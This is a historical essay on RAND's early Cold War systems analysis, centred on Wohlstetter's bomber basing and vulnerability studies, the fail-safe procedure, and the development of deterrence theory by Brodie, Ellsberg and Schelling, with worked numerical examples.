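Burton Klein's group supported similar doubts with case studies of how the military had developed weapons. They also objected to "concurrent engineering", in which the Air Force would buy the factory equipment for a weapon while engineers were still designing it. Parts of the Air Force wanted to do this because it saves time if the design works. But if a test reveals a serious fault, the factory may have to replace its tools as well. In his *Fortune* article Klein blamed the "official refusal to recognize that technological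 progress is highly unpredictable" and argued that too many decision-makers stood in the way of new ideas.

The group's case studies all supported the view it was already forming, which is a reason for some caution. But Hitch, who had more reason than most to defend systems analysis, accepted part of the argument. He advised the Air Force to develop more types of weapon than it meant to buy, because development was cheap compared with production and the right choice might be clearer in a few years. He also thought an analyst who couldn't predict how fast a technology would improve could still calculate how fast it would have to improve to be worth waiting for. Experts could then judge the narrower question of whether it would improve that fast.

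The papers by Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow were about how much research a country pays for, not how to manage it. Suppose a piece of basic research costs 10 and produces knowledge worth 30. If other firms can use most of that knowledge for free, the firm that pays for the research might earn only 6, so it won't do it, even though the country would gain 20. Economists call this a market failure, but it does not establish Klein's claim that research is impossible to plan in detail.

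### What suboptimisation leaves out

By the end of the decade RAND had published textbooks on its methods. Kahn and Mann wrote *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (1957) for the Air Force, and Hitch and McKean wrote *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960) for a wider audience. Hitch and McKean treated defense as a problem of allocating resources at three levels: how much the nation has, how much of it should go to security, and how efficiently the military uses its share. They gave whole chapters to the choice of criteria, to uncertainty and the enemy, and to research and development. The book soon became the manual for McNamara's reforms at the Pentagon. Nearly twenty years later, in *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, Wolf (1979) judged that it had held up remarkably well, though he was a RAND economist.

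Suboptimisation mostly belongs to the third level, and a good answer there can't make up for a bad one higher up. Barlow's team tried to find the best air defense for each possible budget, but they considered the share of the military effort that should go to air defense "far beyond the scope" of their study. A planner could follow all their advice on interceptors and still spend money on them that would have done more good elsewhere.

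Another difficulty is that the enemy can respond to the whole defense at once. An analyst can sometimes find the best arrangement within each weapon system and then combine the results, but *On Suboptimization* (1968), a note from the Center for Naval Analyses, proves that this method is not valid in general when it matters who moves first. The airfield and the depot are a simple case in which the order matters. If the defender has to place his missiles in full view, he will protect the airfield and lose the depot, but he would lose nothing if the attacker had to commit himself first. Defenders usually have to move first, since radar stations and missile sites take years to build and are hard to hide.

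Hitch came to think that analysts should not limit themselves to small problems. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), he argued that they could contribute at high levels as well as low ones, and often could not help at low levels without also working at high ones. He also warned them not to hope that some authority would supply the right objectives. The next year he became McNamara's comptroller.

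## The bomber basing study and the survival of a striking force

RAND's best-known systems analysis began in 1951, when the Air Force asked how SAC should base its bombers overseas. Three years later, Albert Wohlstetter's team recommended that the bombers operate from the United States even in wartime and use overseas bases only to refuel. They argued that Soviet aircraft could otherwise destroy most of the bombers on the ground.

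### The Air Force's question

In May 1951 Charles Hitch offered the question to Wohlstetter, who had recently joined RAND as a part-time consultant. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a sympathetic collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, he first took it for a routine logistics problem and accepted it only after thinking about it over a weekend. A lot of money depended on the answer, since Congress appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad for fiscal year 1952 alone.

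Albert Wohlstetter studied mathematical logic and the philosophy of science at Columbia and left without a doctorate. During the war he managed quality control in a factory, and afterwards he ran research for a company that failed to mass-produce houses. An online biography, *Albert Wohlstetter*, calls him a political scientist, which fits his later career supervising doctoral students in political science at the University of Chicago, but not his training. His colleagues on the study were the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz.

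At first the team mostly compared costs, and the overseas bases looked excellent by that measure. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had told senators that a bomber that had to refuel two or three times in the air could fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) captured this effect in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* by dividing the four-year cost of buying, basing and refuelling a bomber by the number of missions it could fly in a given time. On this basis, a mission from the United States with refuelling in the air cost more than ten times as much as one from the best overseas bases. Even without the difference in the number of missions, it cost more than four times as much.

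The cost gap was much smaller if bombers from the United States landed overseas to refuel. With the same type of bomber, a mission from the United States then cost about two and a half times as much as one from an overseas base. The two systems cost about the same if the speed of SAC's repeat attacks did not matter. Wohlstetter and Rowen declined to choose between the two systems, partly because they did not yet know how vulnerable the overseas bases were.

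The team's final report, R-266 (April 1954), compared basing systems over whole campaigns, in which each system had to destroy the same Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers attacked its bases. The team still measured the result in money, but the total included bombers destroyed on the ground before SAC could use them, so a base that seemed cheap could cost more overall.

### Four distances

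Wohlstetter and colleagues organised the analysis around four distances from a base:

- **Distance to the targets.** The overseas bases nearest to the Soviet Union were 200 to 1,500 nautical miles from their targets. From the United States, the distance was 3,300 to more than 6,000 miles. The B-47, the medium bomber that made up most of the force, could attack a target 1,750 miles away and return without refuelling. Tanker aircraft could extend this, but at a steep price. It cost three times as much to reach 3,600 miles, five times as much to reach 4,200 and ten times as much to reach 5,200.
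- **Distance to good entry points into Soviet defenses.** The short routes from the United States all approach from the north, so the Soviet Union could concentrate its fighters there. Bombers that came from many directions would force it to spread them out. Southern routes also offered more darkness in summer, and the team expected the Soviet Union to have fewer fighters that could operate at night.
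- **Distance to supplies in the United States.** Operating from overseas added more than 50 percent to the peacetime cost of a bomber wing. But once a base was overseas, its exact distance from home made little difference.
- **Distance to the bases from which the enemy could attack.** A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all of them were within reach of medium bombers.

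The 1952 figures had mainly captured the advantage of being close to the Soviet Union, and the team now had to estimate the damage.

### The plan for 1956 and its alternatives

The team started from the Air Force's plan for 1956. SAC would have about 1,600 B-47s, 300 older heavy bombers and a wing of new B-52s. In peacetime it would keep most of them on about 30 bases in the United States. When war broke out, nearly all the combat-ready B-47s would move to about 70 overseas bases, roughly half for operations and half for refuelling and other short stops. The heavy bombers would keep operating from home and use the overseas bases only as stopping points.

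The team compared this plan with four other systems:

- Bombers would fight from overseas bases near the Soviet Union, with more radar, better air defenses and aircraft parked further apart.
- They would fight from overseas bases further back.
- They would fight from the United States and refuel only in the air.
- They would fight from the United States and land at overseas bases to refuel, with some help from tankers.

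The team did not know how strong a Soviet attack would be, so they tried several sizes. In the final comparison, the smaller attack used 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each and 200 Tu-4s, Soviet copies of the B-29. The larger one used 120 bombs and 400 Tu-4s. The Tu-4 lacked the range for a round trip to the United States, so an attack on SAC's home bases required refuelling or one-way missions.

### Bombers lost on the ground

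SAC's bases were good targets. Under Air Force rules, planners put buildings close together to save on roads and construction, so the shops and stores generally stood near the best aiming point for an attack on the aircraft. On most bases, a single 40-kiloton bomb with ordinary accuracy would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the aircraft parked in the open.

SAC already had a plan for getting its bombers off the ground, but crews needed time to carry it out. Eighteen of the 30 bases in the United States were near a coast or the Canadian border, where crews would have less than two hours' warning and in some cases less than one. The team estimated that with the defenses planned for 1956, one mass attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers, but under 20 percent if there was adequate warning.

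Most overseas bases could not expect enough warning to evacuate. About five-sixths of them were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A few bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States and moved to these bases.

An invented example shows how the number of bases affects how many bombers survive an attack. Suppose SAC has 600 bombers spread evenly over 30 bases, and the Soviet Union attacks with 60 bombs. Each bomb has a 0.7 probability of destroying the base it is aimed at and every bomber there. If the attacker aims two bombs at each base, a base survives only if both fail, a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so on average 54 bombers are left. If SAC spreads the same bombers over 60 bases, the attacker has only one bomb for each, so a base survives with a probability of 0.3 and on average 180 bombers are left.

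The attacker can respond by building more bombs. The table shows how many bombers survive on average if it does, and adds a case in which a warning lets 80 percent of the bombers take off in time.

| | 60 bombs | 120 bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bases, no warning | 54 | 5 |
| 60 bases, no warning | 180 | 54 |
| 30 bases, 80% of bombers take off in time | 491 | 481 |

An attacker can cancel the benefit of doubling SAC's bases by doubling its bombs, but extra bombs do little more damage if most of the bombers have already left. Using their own figures, Wohlstetter and colleagues likewise found that spreading the bombers over more bases helped if the Soviet Union used 30 bombs against them but gave very little protection against 120. They therefore preferred defenses that would keep the bombers away from a base when the bombs arrived.

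### Why refuelling bases came out best

A bomber that landed near Soviet territory to refuel would be on the ground for only two or three hours. SAC could prepare many more refuelling bases than it needed, use them irregularly and put dummy B-47s on the empty ones, so an attacker would not know which were worth bombing. Even at the busiest hour, only a small part of the force would be at risk.

These bases were also cheap. Building, equipping and supporting one added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing in the United States. A summer campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much with refuelling in the air as with refuelling on the ground.

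Against the smaller Soviet attack, the improved overseas bases near the Soviet Union came second. Against the larger one, they were as expensive as refuelling in the air. The bases further back, an obvious compromise, did worst because their bombers needed tankers to reach the targets and were still within range of Soviet bombers.

The team also doubted that SAC could destroy the Soviet air force first and move overseas afterwards. Even short-range Soviet aircraft could reach many of the overseas bases, so SAC would have to destroy almost the entire Soviet air force to make those bases safe. By then it would already have bombed most of the industrial targets and would have little reason to move.

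Their case had some gaps. They considered only the bombers the Air Force already planned to have and, in most calculations, only industrial targets. They acknowledged that overseas bases had an advantage in attacks meant to slow a Soviet army, which would require SAC to react quickly. They dealt briefly with allied politics, though they argued that there were enough possible sites to insure against losing some.

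### Briefings, resistance and a partial decision

RAND gave the Air Force a short Top Secret summary, R-244-S, in March 1953. Zarate and Sokolski write that many people in the Defense Department, the Air Force and SAC resisted its conclusions, some of them reflexively. Wohlstetter and his colleagues spent several months briefing officers and officials. By late 1953, according to Zarate and Sokolski, the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion and begun planning to relocate SAC's primary bases to the United States.

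The word "relocate" overstates the change. Under the old plan, about three-quarters of the medium bombers were already in the United States in peacetime, and RAND's advice was mainly about where they should go in wartime. The Air Force had not fully accepted that advice when R-266 came out in April 1954. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote only that the Air Force "appears to contemplate" operating some medium-bomber wings from home, though they did call the 1956 plan the "formerly programmed" system.

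The Air Force also rejected the refuelling method that RAND preferred and chose to refuel its bombers in the air, as Vick and Ashby explain in *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, RAND's own history of its research on air bases. Air Force leaders cared less about the cost than RAND did because they expected the government to pay for nuclear forces, and it did. The specification problem therefore remained, because RAND's way of comparing the systems made sense if money was scarce, but in the 1950s SAC could get more of it.

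Vick and Ashby give two other reasons. Hydrogen bombs made the overseas refuelling bases more vulnerable, and General LeMay, who commanded SAC, wanted more B-52s and wanted to stop depending on overseas bases. The point about hydrogen bombs is sound, although Vick and Ashby date the first Soviet one to 1954, a year too late.

The evidence on LeMay is thinner. Vick and Ashby take his motives from Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), a popular history of the nuclear strategists. These motives are plausible, since LeMay consistently put ballistic missiles last among SAC's funding priorities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But if Kaplan is right, LeMay had no attachment to overseas bases, so he and RAND disagreed more about what to buy than about the danger. SAC's officers were not uniformly hostile either. In the acknowledgments to R-266, Wohlstetter thanked members of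 SAC's staff for their help.

The Air Force eventually settled on a mixture of early warning, fighter defenses, dispersal and a ground alert, which kept some bombers ready to take off. In June 1956 Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, told a Senate committee that a program to disperse SAC's bases in the United States would be well under way in the coming fiscal year. Dispersal was expensive. In a 1952 study of spreading one wing of heavy bombers over three bases, RAND's cost analysts found that the largest extra expense was personnel.

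Progress was slow. McGlothlin's *A Method for Studying the SAC Base Dispersal Problem* (1957) records that a RAND committee was still working out how to simulate the dispersal of SAC's bases that year. A later RAND memorandum, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, describes the B-47s as "highly concentrated" and recommends that SAC disperse them to other American airfields in an emergency. It suggests "Reflex", SAC's practice of rotating bombers through overseas bases, as a model, so SAC had clearly not given up those bases. In December 1959 Major General Dale O. Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, was still defending overseas bases in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He argued that overseas missile bases would force an attacker either to strike them first, which would warn the United States, or to try to hit everything at once.

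### Missiles and shelters

Even before R-266 came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman were working on the threat of a missile attack, which would give SAC three minutes' warning at most. That would be too little time for an evacuation, the main defense in R-266, so the last row of the table in the invented example would no longer apply.

In D-2270, an internal paper of February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed that the Air Force had adopted every RAND recommendation for protecting its bombers. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could still destroy more than 80 percent of the bombers, with at least 95 percent confidence. These missiles would need less than a third of the nuclear material that Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have for its bombs in 1960.

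Wohlstetter and Hoffman's solution exploited the missile's poor accuracy. In R-266 the team had rejected shelters as the main protection for bombers because an enemy aircraft could drop a large bomb close to its target, but a missile was likely to miss by miles. The two men considered an underground shelter that could withstand a blast pressure of 55 pounds per square inch, and a much tougher one that would fail only if the bomb's crater reached it.

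The earlier formula for the chance of destroying a small target, P = 1 − 0.5^(R/CEP)², shows why shelters looked so good. For a 500-kiloton warhead with a CEP of three nautical miles:

| Aircraft | Lethal radius | Chance that one missile destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 17,400 feet | 47% |
| In the 55-pound shelter | 3,600 feet | 2.7% |
| In the toughest shelter | 600 feet | less than 0.1% |

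The first shelter cuts the lethal radius to about a fifth, and because the formula squares the radius, the chance of destruction falls further, to about a seventeenth. Parking aircraft further apart without shelters helped much less, reducing the losses on a base by a third at best, because the blast covered such a large area.

A shelter built to withstand 55 pounds per square inch of blast pressure would cost about $567,000 per aircraft. Wohlstetter and Hoffman compared two forces with the same budget, one with fewer bombers but with shelters for them. The sheltered force had more bombers left even after a light missile attack. If the Soviet Union fired about 300 missiles at once, SAC would lose about 30 percent of its medium bombers in these shelters. It would lose 2 percent in the toughest shelters, but nobody yet knew whether anyone could build those or what they would cost.

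All of this depended on missiles staying inaccurate. If the CEP fell from three nautical miles to half a mile, one missile's chance of destroying an aircraft in the 55-pound shelter would rise from 2.7 percent to about 62 percent. Wohlstetter and Hoffman described their defense as one against missiles or weapons with similar limits, and wrote that SAC would need other protection against accurate attacks with large bombs.

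They also argued that if SAC could not survive a first strike, the United States could hurt the Soviet Union badly only by attacking first. Soviet leaders would know this and have a stronger reason to strike first themselves, so both countries would be "trigger happy". R-266 had treated the bombers' vulnerability mainly as a cost, but they now also saw it as a reason a war might start.

### The 1956 report

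Wohlstetter, Hoffman and Rowen developed this argument in R-290, the 1956 report that criticised official war games for assuming enough warning of an attack. As Zarate and Sokolski summarise it, American planners had expected a large, direct attack on cities and industry. R-290 instead considered a smaller, low-flying attack on SAC itself.

They found four main weaknesses. SAC would have too little warning of bombers and almost none of missiles. It needed hours, sometimes days, to bring together its crews, aircraft and bombs. It kept too much of its force in too few places, in buildings that could not withstand even a near miss. An attack could also cut its communications, so the surviving bombers might not be able to retaliate together.

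More bombers would not solve these problems. In the invented example, if SAC doubles its force to 1,200 but keeps it on the same 30 bases without warning, 108 bombers survive the 60-bomb attack. With the original 600 bombers and good warning, 491 survive.

The report made more than 50 recommendations. It recommended that SAC extend the radar network and move its bases deeper inside it, keep more crews ready, and prepare spare airfields. It also recommended putting future missiles in hardened underground silos and installing alarms that would alert every base at once if a nuclear bomb exploded on any of them.

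The RAND analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could carry out such an attack, but that they did not think it was about to. Whether it would attack depended on Soviet intentions, which they had not tried to calculate.

### "Fail-safe"

Faster reactions brought a new danger, because radar often picks up objects that nobody can identify. If SAC waited until it was certain, it might lose its bombers on the ground, but sending them to attack might start a war over a flock of geese or an off-course airliner.

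SAC's existing evacuation plan was also the first step of its war plan. If there was time, the bombers would load up and leave for their overseas bases. In R-266, Wohlstetter and colleagues advised SAC to separate the two plans and give priority to saving the bombers. They suggested that an evacuation start automatically when the number of unidentified aircraft on the radar was unusual enough. SAC could set the threshold so low that false alarms would send the bombers up two or three times a year, which would be good practice.

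In R-290 this became the procedure that RAND called "fail-safe":

1. When SAC gets a warning it cannot confirm, the bombers that are ready for combat take off.
2. They fly along set routes to points that planners have chosen in advance.
3. At these points they turn around and go home, unless they receive a definite order to continue to their targets.

The most important feature of fail-safe is that bombers return home if their radio fails. If they had orders to attack unless recalled, a broken radio could start a war. Fail-safe therefore let SAC respond to a doubtful warning without committing the country to war.

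Under this procedure, a real order to attack might not get through, especially if the enemy had already damaged SAC's communications. Bombers that came back also needed fuel, maintenance and rested crews, and by 1961 it took about eight hours to get them ready again. An enemy who could cause a false alarm might therefore find part of the force unprepared a few hours later.

SAC eventually used the fail-safe procedure, under the name "positive control", but Zarate and Sokolski report that SAC took much longer to accept it than some of the other recommendations. Fail-safe is probably the most impressive idea in these studies, because it did not depend on a correct guess about Soviet strength. It would be useful even if the Soviets never attacked, since false alarms were certain to happen.

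Zarate and Sokolski also trace several later inventions to R-290. In the late 1950s, Fred Iklé, Gerald Aronson and Albert Madansky at RAND developed the idea behind permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the RAND engineer Paul Baran designed a communications network that could keep working after an attack, and his ideas later contributed to the internet. The link to Baran's design is fairly loose, since R-290 drew attention to the problem but did not contain his solution.

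### How much difference the studies made

The timing suggests that the basing study influenced the Air Force. RAND delivered its summary in March 1953, and the plans began to change within a year. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the change to the growing Soviet stockpile of nuclear weapons, which the Air Force could see without RAND's help. They also pointed out that existing plans already contained much of what they recommended. SAC had an evacuation plan and already intended to operate its heavy bombers from home, and most of the overseas sites they wanted were on the Air Force's list. They may have overstated this overlap a little to make their advice easier to accept. Most likely, RAND gave the Air Force a much clearer account of the danger and made it act sooner on changes it already had some reason to make.

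Some accounts give RAND too much credit for inventions. Vick and Ashby list underground bomber shelters among the ideas that originated at RAND. But Wohlstetter and Hoffman modelled their shelter, designed to withstand 55 pounds per square inch, on one by the Joint Air Defense Board, a military body, and called the board's design "quite ingenious". Zarate and Sokolski write that before R-290, engineers thought no structure could withstand more than 30 or 40 pounds per square inch, until Paul Weidlinger, working with RAND, designed a missile silo to withstand 200. The board's design had already passed that limit by early 1954, though Weidlinger's silo was still a large advance. Bomber shelters mattered less than RAND had hoped. Its staff were still urging the Air Force to build one for the B-52 in 1959, and the Air Force relied mainly on warning, alert and dispersal.

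The assumptions about Soviet strength are a more serious problem. Wohlstetter and Hoffman treated 150 Soviet missiles as a realistic threat for about 1960. According to Vick and Ashby, the Soviet Union had no intercontinental missiles in 1960 and four in 1961, when the United States had 63. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had said that shelters would save money "provided the threat is a real one", a condition that was not met in 1960.

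The studies still have some value. Bases and radar take years to build, so the Air Force could not wait until it had counted the missiles. Wohlstetter and colleagues also admitted that they did not reliably know what the Soviet Union would be able to do in 1956, and they preferred systems that would work against either a weak or a strong attack. But testing a range of assumptions helps only if the range includes the truth, and in every case they tested in detail, they assumed that Soviet leaders would be willing to attack.

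The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, a sceptical essay on nuclear alarmism, finds some reason to question whether policymakers listened to the strategists in general as much as people often claim. But Hounshell thinks the basing study did influence Air Force policy, perhaps more than any other RAND systems study up to 1962.

Several of the best-known books on RAND tell its history largely through Wohlstetter's study and treat his methods as the RAND style. Hounshell criticizes this, comparing it to describing an elephant from its tail. The study was unusual even among RAND's systems analyses. Paxson and Barlow had taken on a whole form of warfare, while Wohlstetter spent almost three years on one decision that the Air Force had to make. He worked with three main colleagues and had informal help from about a dozen other people.

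## Deterrence theory at RAND and its outside sources

Wohlstetter's team studied whether SAC's bombers could survive an attack and retaliate. The underlying idea, that a country will not attack if it expects retaliation, came from outside RAND. The political scientist Bernard Brodie made the early case for nuclear deterrence at Yale in 1945 and 1946, and he joined RAND only in 1951. Some recent accounts credit RAND with that case, probably because Brodie later became one of its best-known strategists. RAND's researchers mostly added an account of when deterrence might fail, and they disagreed about how likely it was to fail.

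### Deterrence before RAND

Brodie recalled in his 1978 essay *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that his first paper on the subject, "The Atomic Bomb and American Security", appeared in the autumn of 1945. He then expanded it into two chapters of a book. A draft of the book, *Atomic Power and World Order*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, is dated New Haven, 15 February 1946, when Project RAND was barely under way at Douglas Aircraft. The book came out that year as *The Absolute Weapon*, and *Time* identified all five authors as members of Yale's Institute of International Studies.

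Many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought that it favoured whoever struck first. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in the chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. An attacker who expected to lose its own cities a few hours or days later would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities first. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. Brodie concluded that armed forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, now had a different chief purpose, which "must be to avert them."

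Brodie did not think the bomb would prevent every kind of aggression. Hitler had made several gains without fighting because other governments dreaded a war, and Brodie feared the bomb would make this sort of blackmail easier.

Brodie had his own sources. The economist Jacob Viner had argued in a paper of 16 November 1945 that it would make little difference whether country A lost its cities at nine in the morning and country B at noon, or the other way round. In September 1944, a committee of bomb scientists that included Enrico Fermi had written that fear of retaliation might "paralyze the aggressor", though they did not count on this. Wohlstetter described both documents in a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Zarate and Sokolski reprinted.

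### Who first saw that the bombers were vulnerable

Wohlstetter also used his letter to claim credit for the distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces, which he said he had introduced at the start of the 1950s. He claimed that nobody before then had treated nuclear attack on the nuclear forces themselves as a serious problem.

Wohlstetter found two incompatible pictures of nuclear war in the scientists' early writing. In one, two men with machine guns face each other in a small room, and whoever fires first survives. In the other, two countries destroy each other's cities but don't attack each other's bombers, which then retaliate. Neither picture gives anyone a reason to design a force that can survive an attack, because retaliation is impossible in the first and automatic in the second. Wohlstetter thought that Viner and Brodie had developed only the second. Viner had dismissed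 the problem in a sentence, because he assumed that no country would be foolish enough to keep its bombs in a few vulnerable places, which is more or less what the Strategic Air Command (SAC) did.

Brodie maintained in 1978 that his early essay had already called for extraordinary measures to protect the retaliatory force from surprise attack. The text supports him better than Wohlstetter allowed. Brodie wanted the force spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and aircraft underground where possible. It would have its own communications and a commander who could act if the government had been destroyed. But he was mainly concerned that the force not depend on ruined cities for supplies. He doubted that bombing alone could put launching sites out of action, because the Allies had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on German rocket sites without fully succeeding. He also did not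 estimate how many weapons would survive a deliberate attack on them.

Brodie stated the requirement in 1946, and RAND found in the early 1950s that SAC did not meet it. Wohlstetter deserves credit for the analysis and probably for the terms, but much less credit for the principle. RAND had been slow to see the problem. Wohlstetter otherwise admired its bombing and air defense studies of 1950 to 1953, but wrote that they had the same "tunnel vision" as the military plans.

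RAND was one of several places where people worked on deterrence theory. Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, called Brodie the first of the new strategists "in time and in distinction", and listed Yale, Princeton, MIT and Harvard among the centers of the profession. RAND hired Brodie from Yale and William Kaufmann from Princeton. Thomas Schelling was an economist at Yale before he spent a year on RAND's staff in 1958–59 and then moved to Harvard.

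### Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age*

Brodie spent much of the 1950s at RAND studying what deterrence required of a government that adopted it. *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) starts with Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who argued in the 1920s that bombers attacking cities would decide wars quickly. Brodie thought the Second World War had exposed serious faults in Douhet's theory, but that nuclear weapons had then made its central claim much more plausible.

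He rejected preventive war, in which the United States would attack before the Soviet Union grew stronger. That left deterrence, which he considered a peculiar policy. The country has to keep a force constantly ready for a mission it hopes never to carry out. The force gets no experience of that mission, and nobody can tell from a year of peace whether the force prevented a war or the enemy never intended to start one.

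Brodie's first priority was therefore to protect the retaliatory force. He also wanted some shelters for civilians, and enough conventional forces to fight limited wars, because an enemy might not believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over something small. He gave a chapter, "Strategy Wears a Dollar Sign", to costs, but he was less attached to calculation than RAND's economists. He kept asking what a war would be for, and found it hard to name a political aim worth a nuclear exchange.

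He later came to think that deterrence worked partly because people were not sure it would. The *Virginia Quarterly Review* quotes his remark that a "lurking fear" of failure in a crisis discourages governments from tempting fate.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Wohlstetter thought people had far too little of this fear. RAND issued his *The Delicate Balance of Terror* as a Paper in 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959. According to Brodie, Wohlstetter wrote it out of frustration with the Air Force, which had vehemently rejected concrete shelters for bombers. Officers compared the shelters to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

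The article attacked the belief that once both sides had nuclear weapons, neither could rationally use them. Wohlstetter found this belief almost everywhere, among journalists, generals and the leaders of both American parties. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with missiles to carry them and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate places, each would have about one chance in a million of surviving an attack on that scale.

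He listed six conditions a retaliatory force must meet, and called them hurdles because a force that fails any one cannot retaliate. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for a force of 300 bombers, each of which could destroy one target.

| Condition | Share that succeeds | Bombers left |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without too many accidents or false alarms | – | 300 |
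| Survive the enemy's attack | 20% | 60 |
| Receive the decision to retaliate | 80% | 48 |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel for the mission | 75% | 36 |
| Get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles | 50% | 18 |
| Destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation | 67% | 12 |

If the same force struck first, it would avoid the losses in the second and third rows and destroy 75 targets. Counting the two sides' bombers before a war would not reveal this difference, which is why Wohlstetter thought the United States was addressing the wrong problem when it responded to Sputnik with more bombers and missiles.

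A weapon that did well at one hurdle often did badly at another. Polaris submarines were hard for an enemy to find, but they were also hard to reach with orders, and their missiles were too small to carry many decoys. Spreading bombers over more bases helped only up to a point. A squadron of heavy bombers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it on the ground might cost $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

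The last hurdle could be as difficult as the others. He calculated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters. The attacker would need about 60 weapons if they had good shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if they had deep rock shelters.

He called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks" and also asked what the Soviet Union might gain by attacking. The country had recovered from the Second World War, in which more than 20 million of its citizens died. A first strike would be the "sensible choice" if Soviet leaders expected to lose fewer people than that in a war they started, and expected something worse if they waited, such as a revolt spreading from eastern Europe or an American attack.

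In 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's unofficial magazine, reprinted Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Its editor concluded in the introduction that American strength had to be "overwhelming", a convenient reading for the Air Force. Wohlstetter did want to spend more, but he had written the article to oppose the habit of measuring deterrence by the size of the force.

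Brodie agreed that American bombers were vulnerable but rejected the title of Wohlstetter's "The Delicate Balance of Terror." In a 1978 essay, he wrote that the balance had never been delicate and never could be, because people are deeply reluctant to take monumental risks. He was also nearly certain that no attack would come without a political crisis first. He and Wohlstetter agreed about how many bombers might survive an attack but disagreed about how Soviet leaders would behave if that number was small, and RAND's calculations provided little evidence on that question.

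### The fear of surprise attack

A government might also strike first because it fears that the other side is about to. A simplified model shows when this would pay.

Suppose that a Soviet leader puts the cost of peace at 0, the cost of striking first at *a*, and the cost of being struck first at *b*, which is larger than *a*. He thinks there is a probability *p* that the United States is about to attack. If he waits, he loses *b* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so waiting costs him *pb* on average. Striking costs him *a*. He does better to strike when *pb* is greater than *a*, which means when

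p > a/b

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 0.6, so he will wait unless he thinks the probability of an American attack is higher than 0.6. If the United States protects its bombers so well that a Soviet first strike would bring almost full retaliation, raising *a* to 95, the threshold rises to 0.95. A false alarm or a misread signal is then much less likely to start a war.

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, set out a more general version in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), where he called the threshold the "critical risk". His version allows for a bad peace: if peace brings a loss of *c*, the threshold becomes (a − c)/(b − c). If the Soviet Union is losing a war in Europe, for example, *c* might be 40. With *b* at 100, the threshold then drops from 0.6 to 0.33 if *a* is 60, but only from 0.95 to about 0.92 if *a* is 95. If peace looks worse than striking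 first, the leader will strike even if he has no fear of an American attack. The formula expresses Wohlstetter's point about comparative risks, and Ellsberg described his paper as partly an attempt to formalise Wohlstetter's article.

Ellsberg used the model to criticise the United States' earlier decision to put medium-range missiles in Europe without shelters. The government had bought the missiles to strengthen deterrence, but they could weaken it in two ways. First, they could lower the threshold. Soviet missiles and bombers could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would add very little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first, but they would do great damage if the United States struck first. If they raised *a* from 60 to 62 and *b* from 100 to 130, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.48. Second, the missiles made an American first strike more attractive,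 and Soviet leaders might notice this and raise their estimate of *p*.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". In his best-known example, a householder and a burglar, both armed, meet at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

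Schelling had trained as a macroeconomist, and he looked for something like the multiplier economists use to trace how one person's spending becomes another's income. In an invented example, each side starts with a 0.2 estimate that the other will attack, then repeatedly revises it to 0.2 plus half of what it believes the other's estimate to be. The estimates rise to 0.3, then to 0.35, and settle at 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so neither side strikes. If each side adds four-fifths instead of half, the estimates pass 0.6 after four rounds and keep rising. Protected forces raise the threshold and also give each side less reason to react to the other's fear.

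Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this reasoning sometimes contradicted ordinary ideas about disarmament. Suppose a treaty allows each side 20 missiles, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying the enemy missile it is aimed at. A first strike leaves the victim with four. If the treaty allows 100 each, the victim keeps 20. The larger forces may be safer if 20 missiles are enough to deter an attack and four are not.

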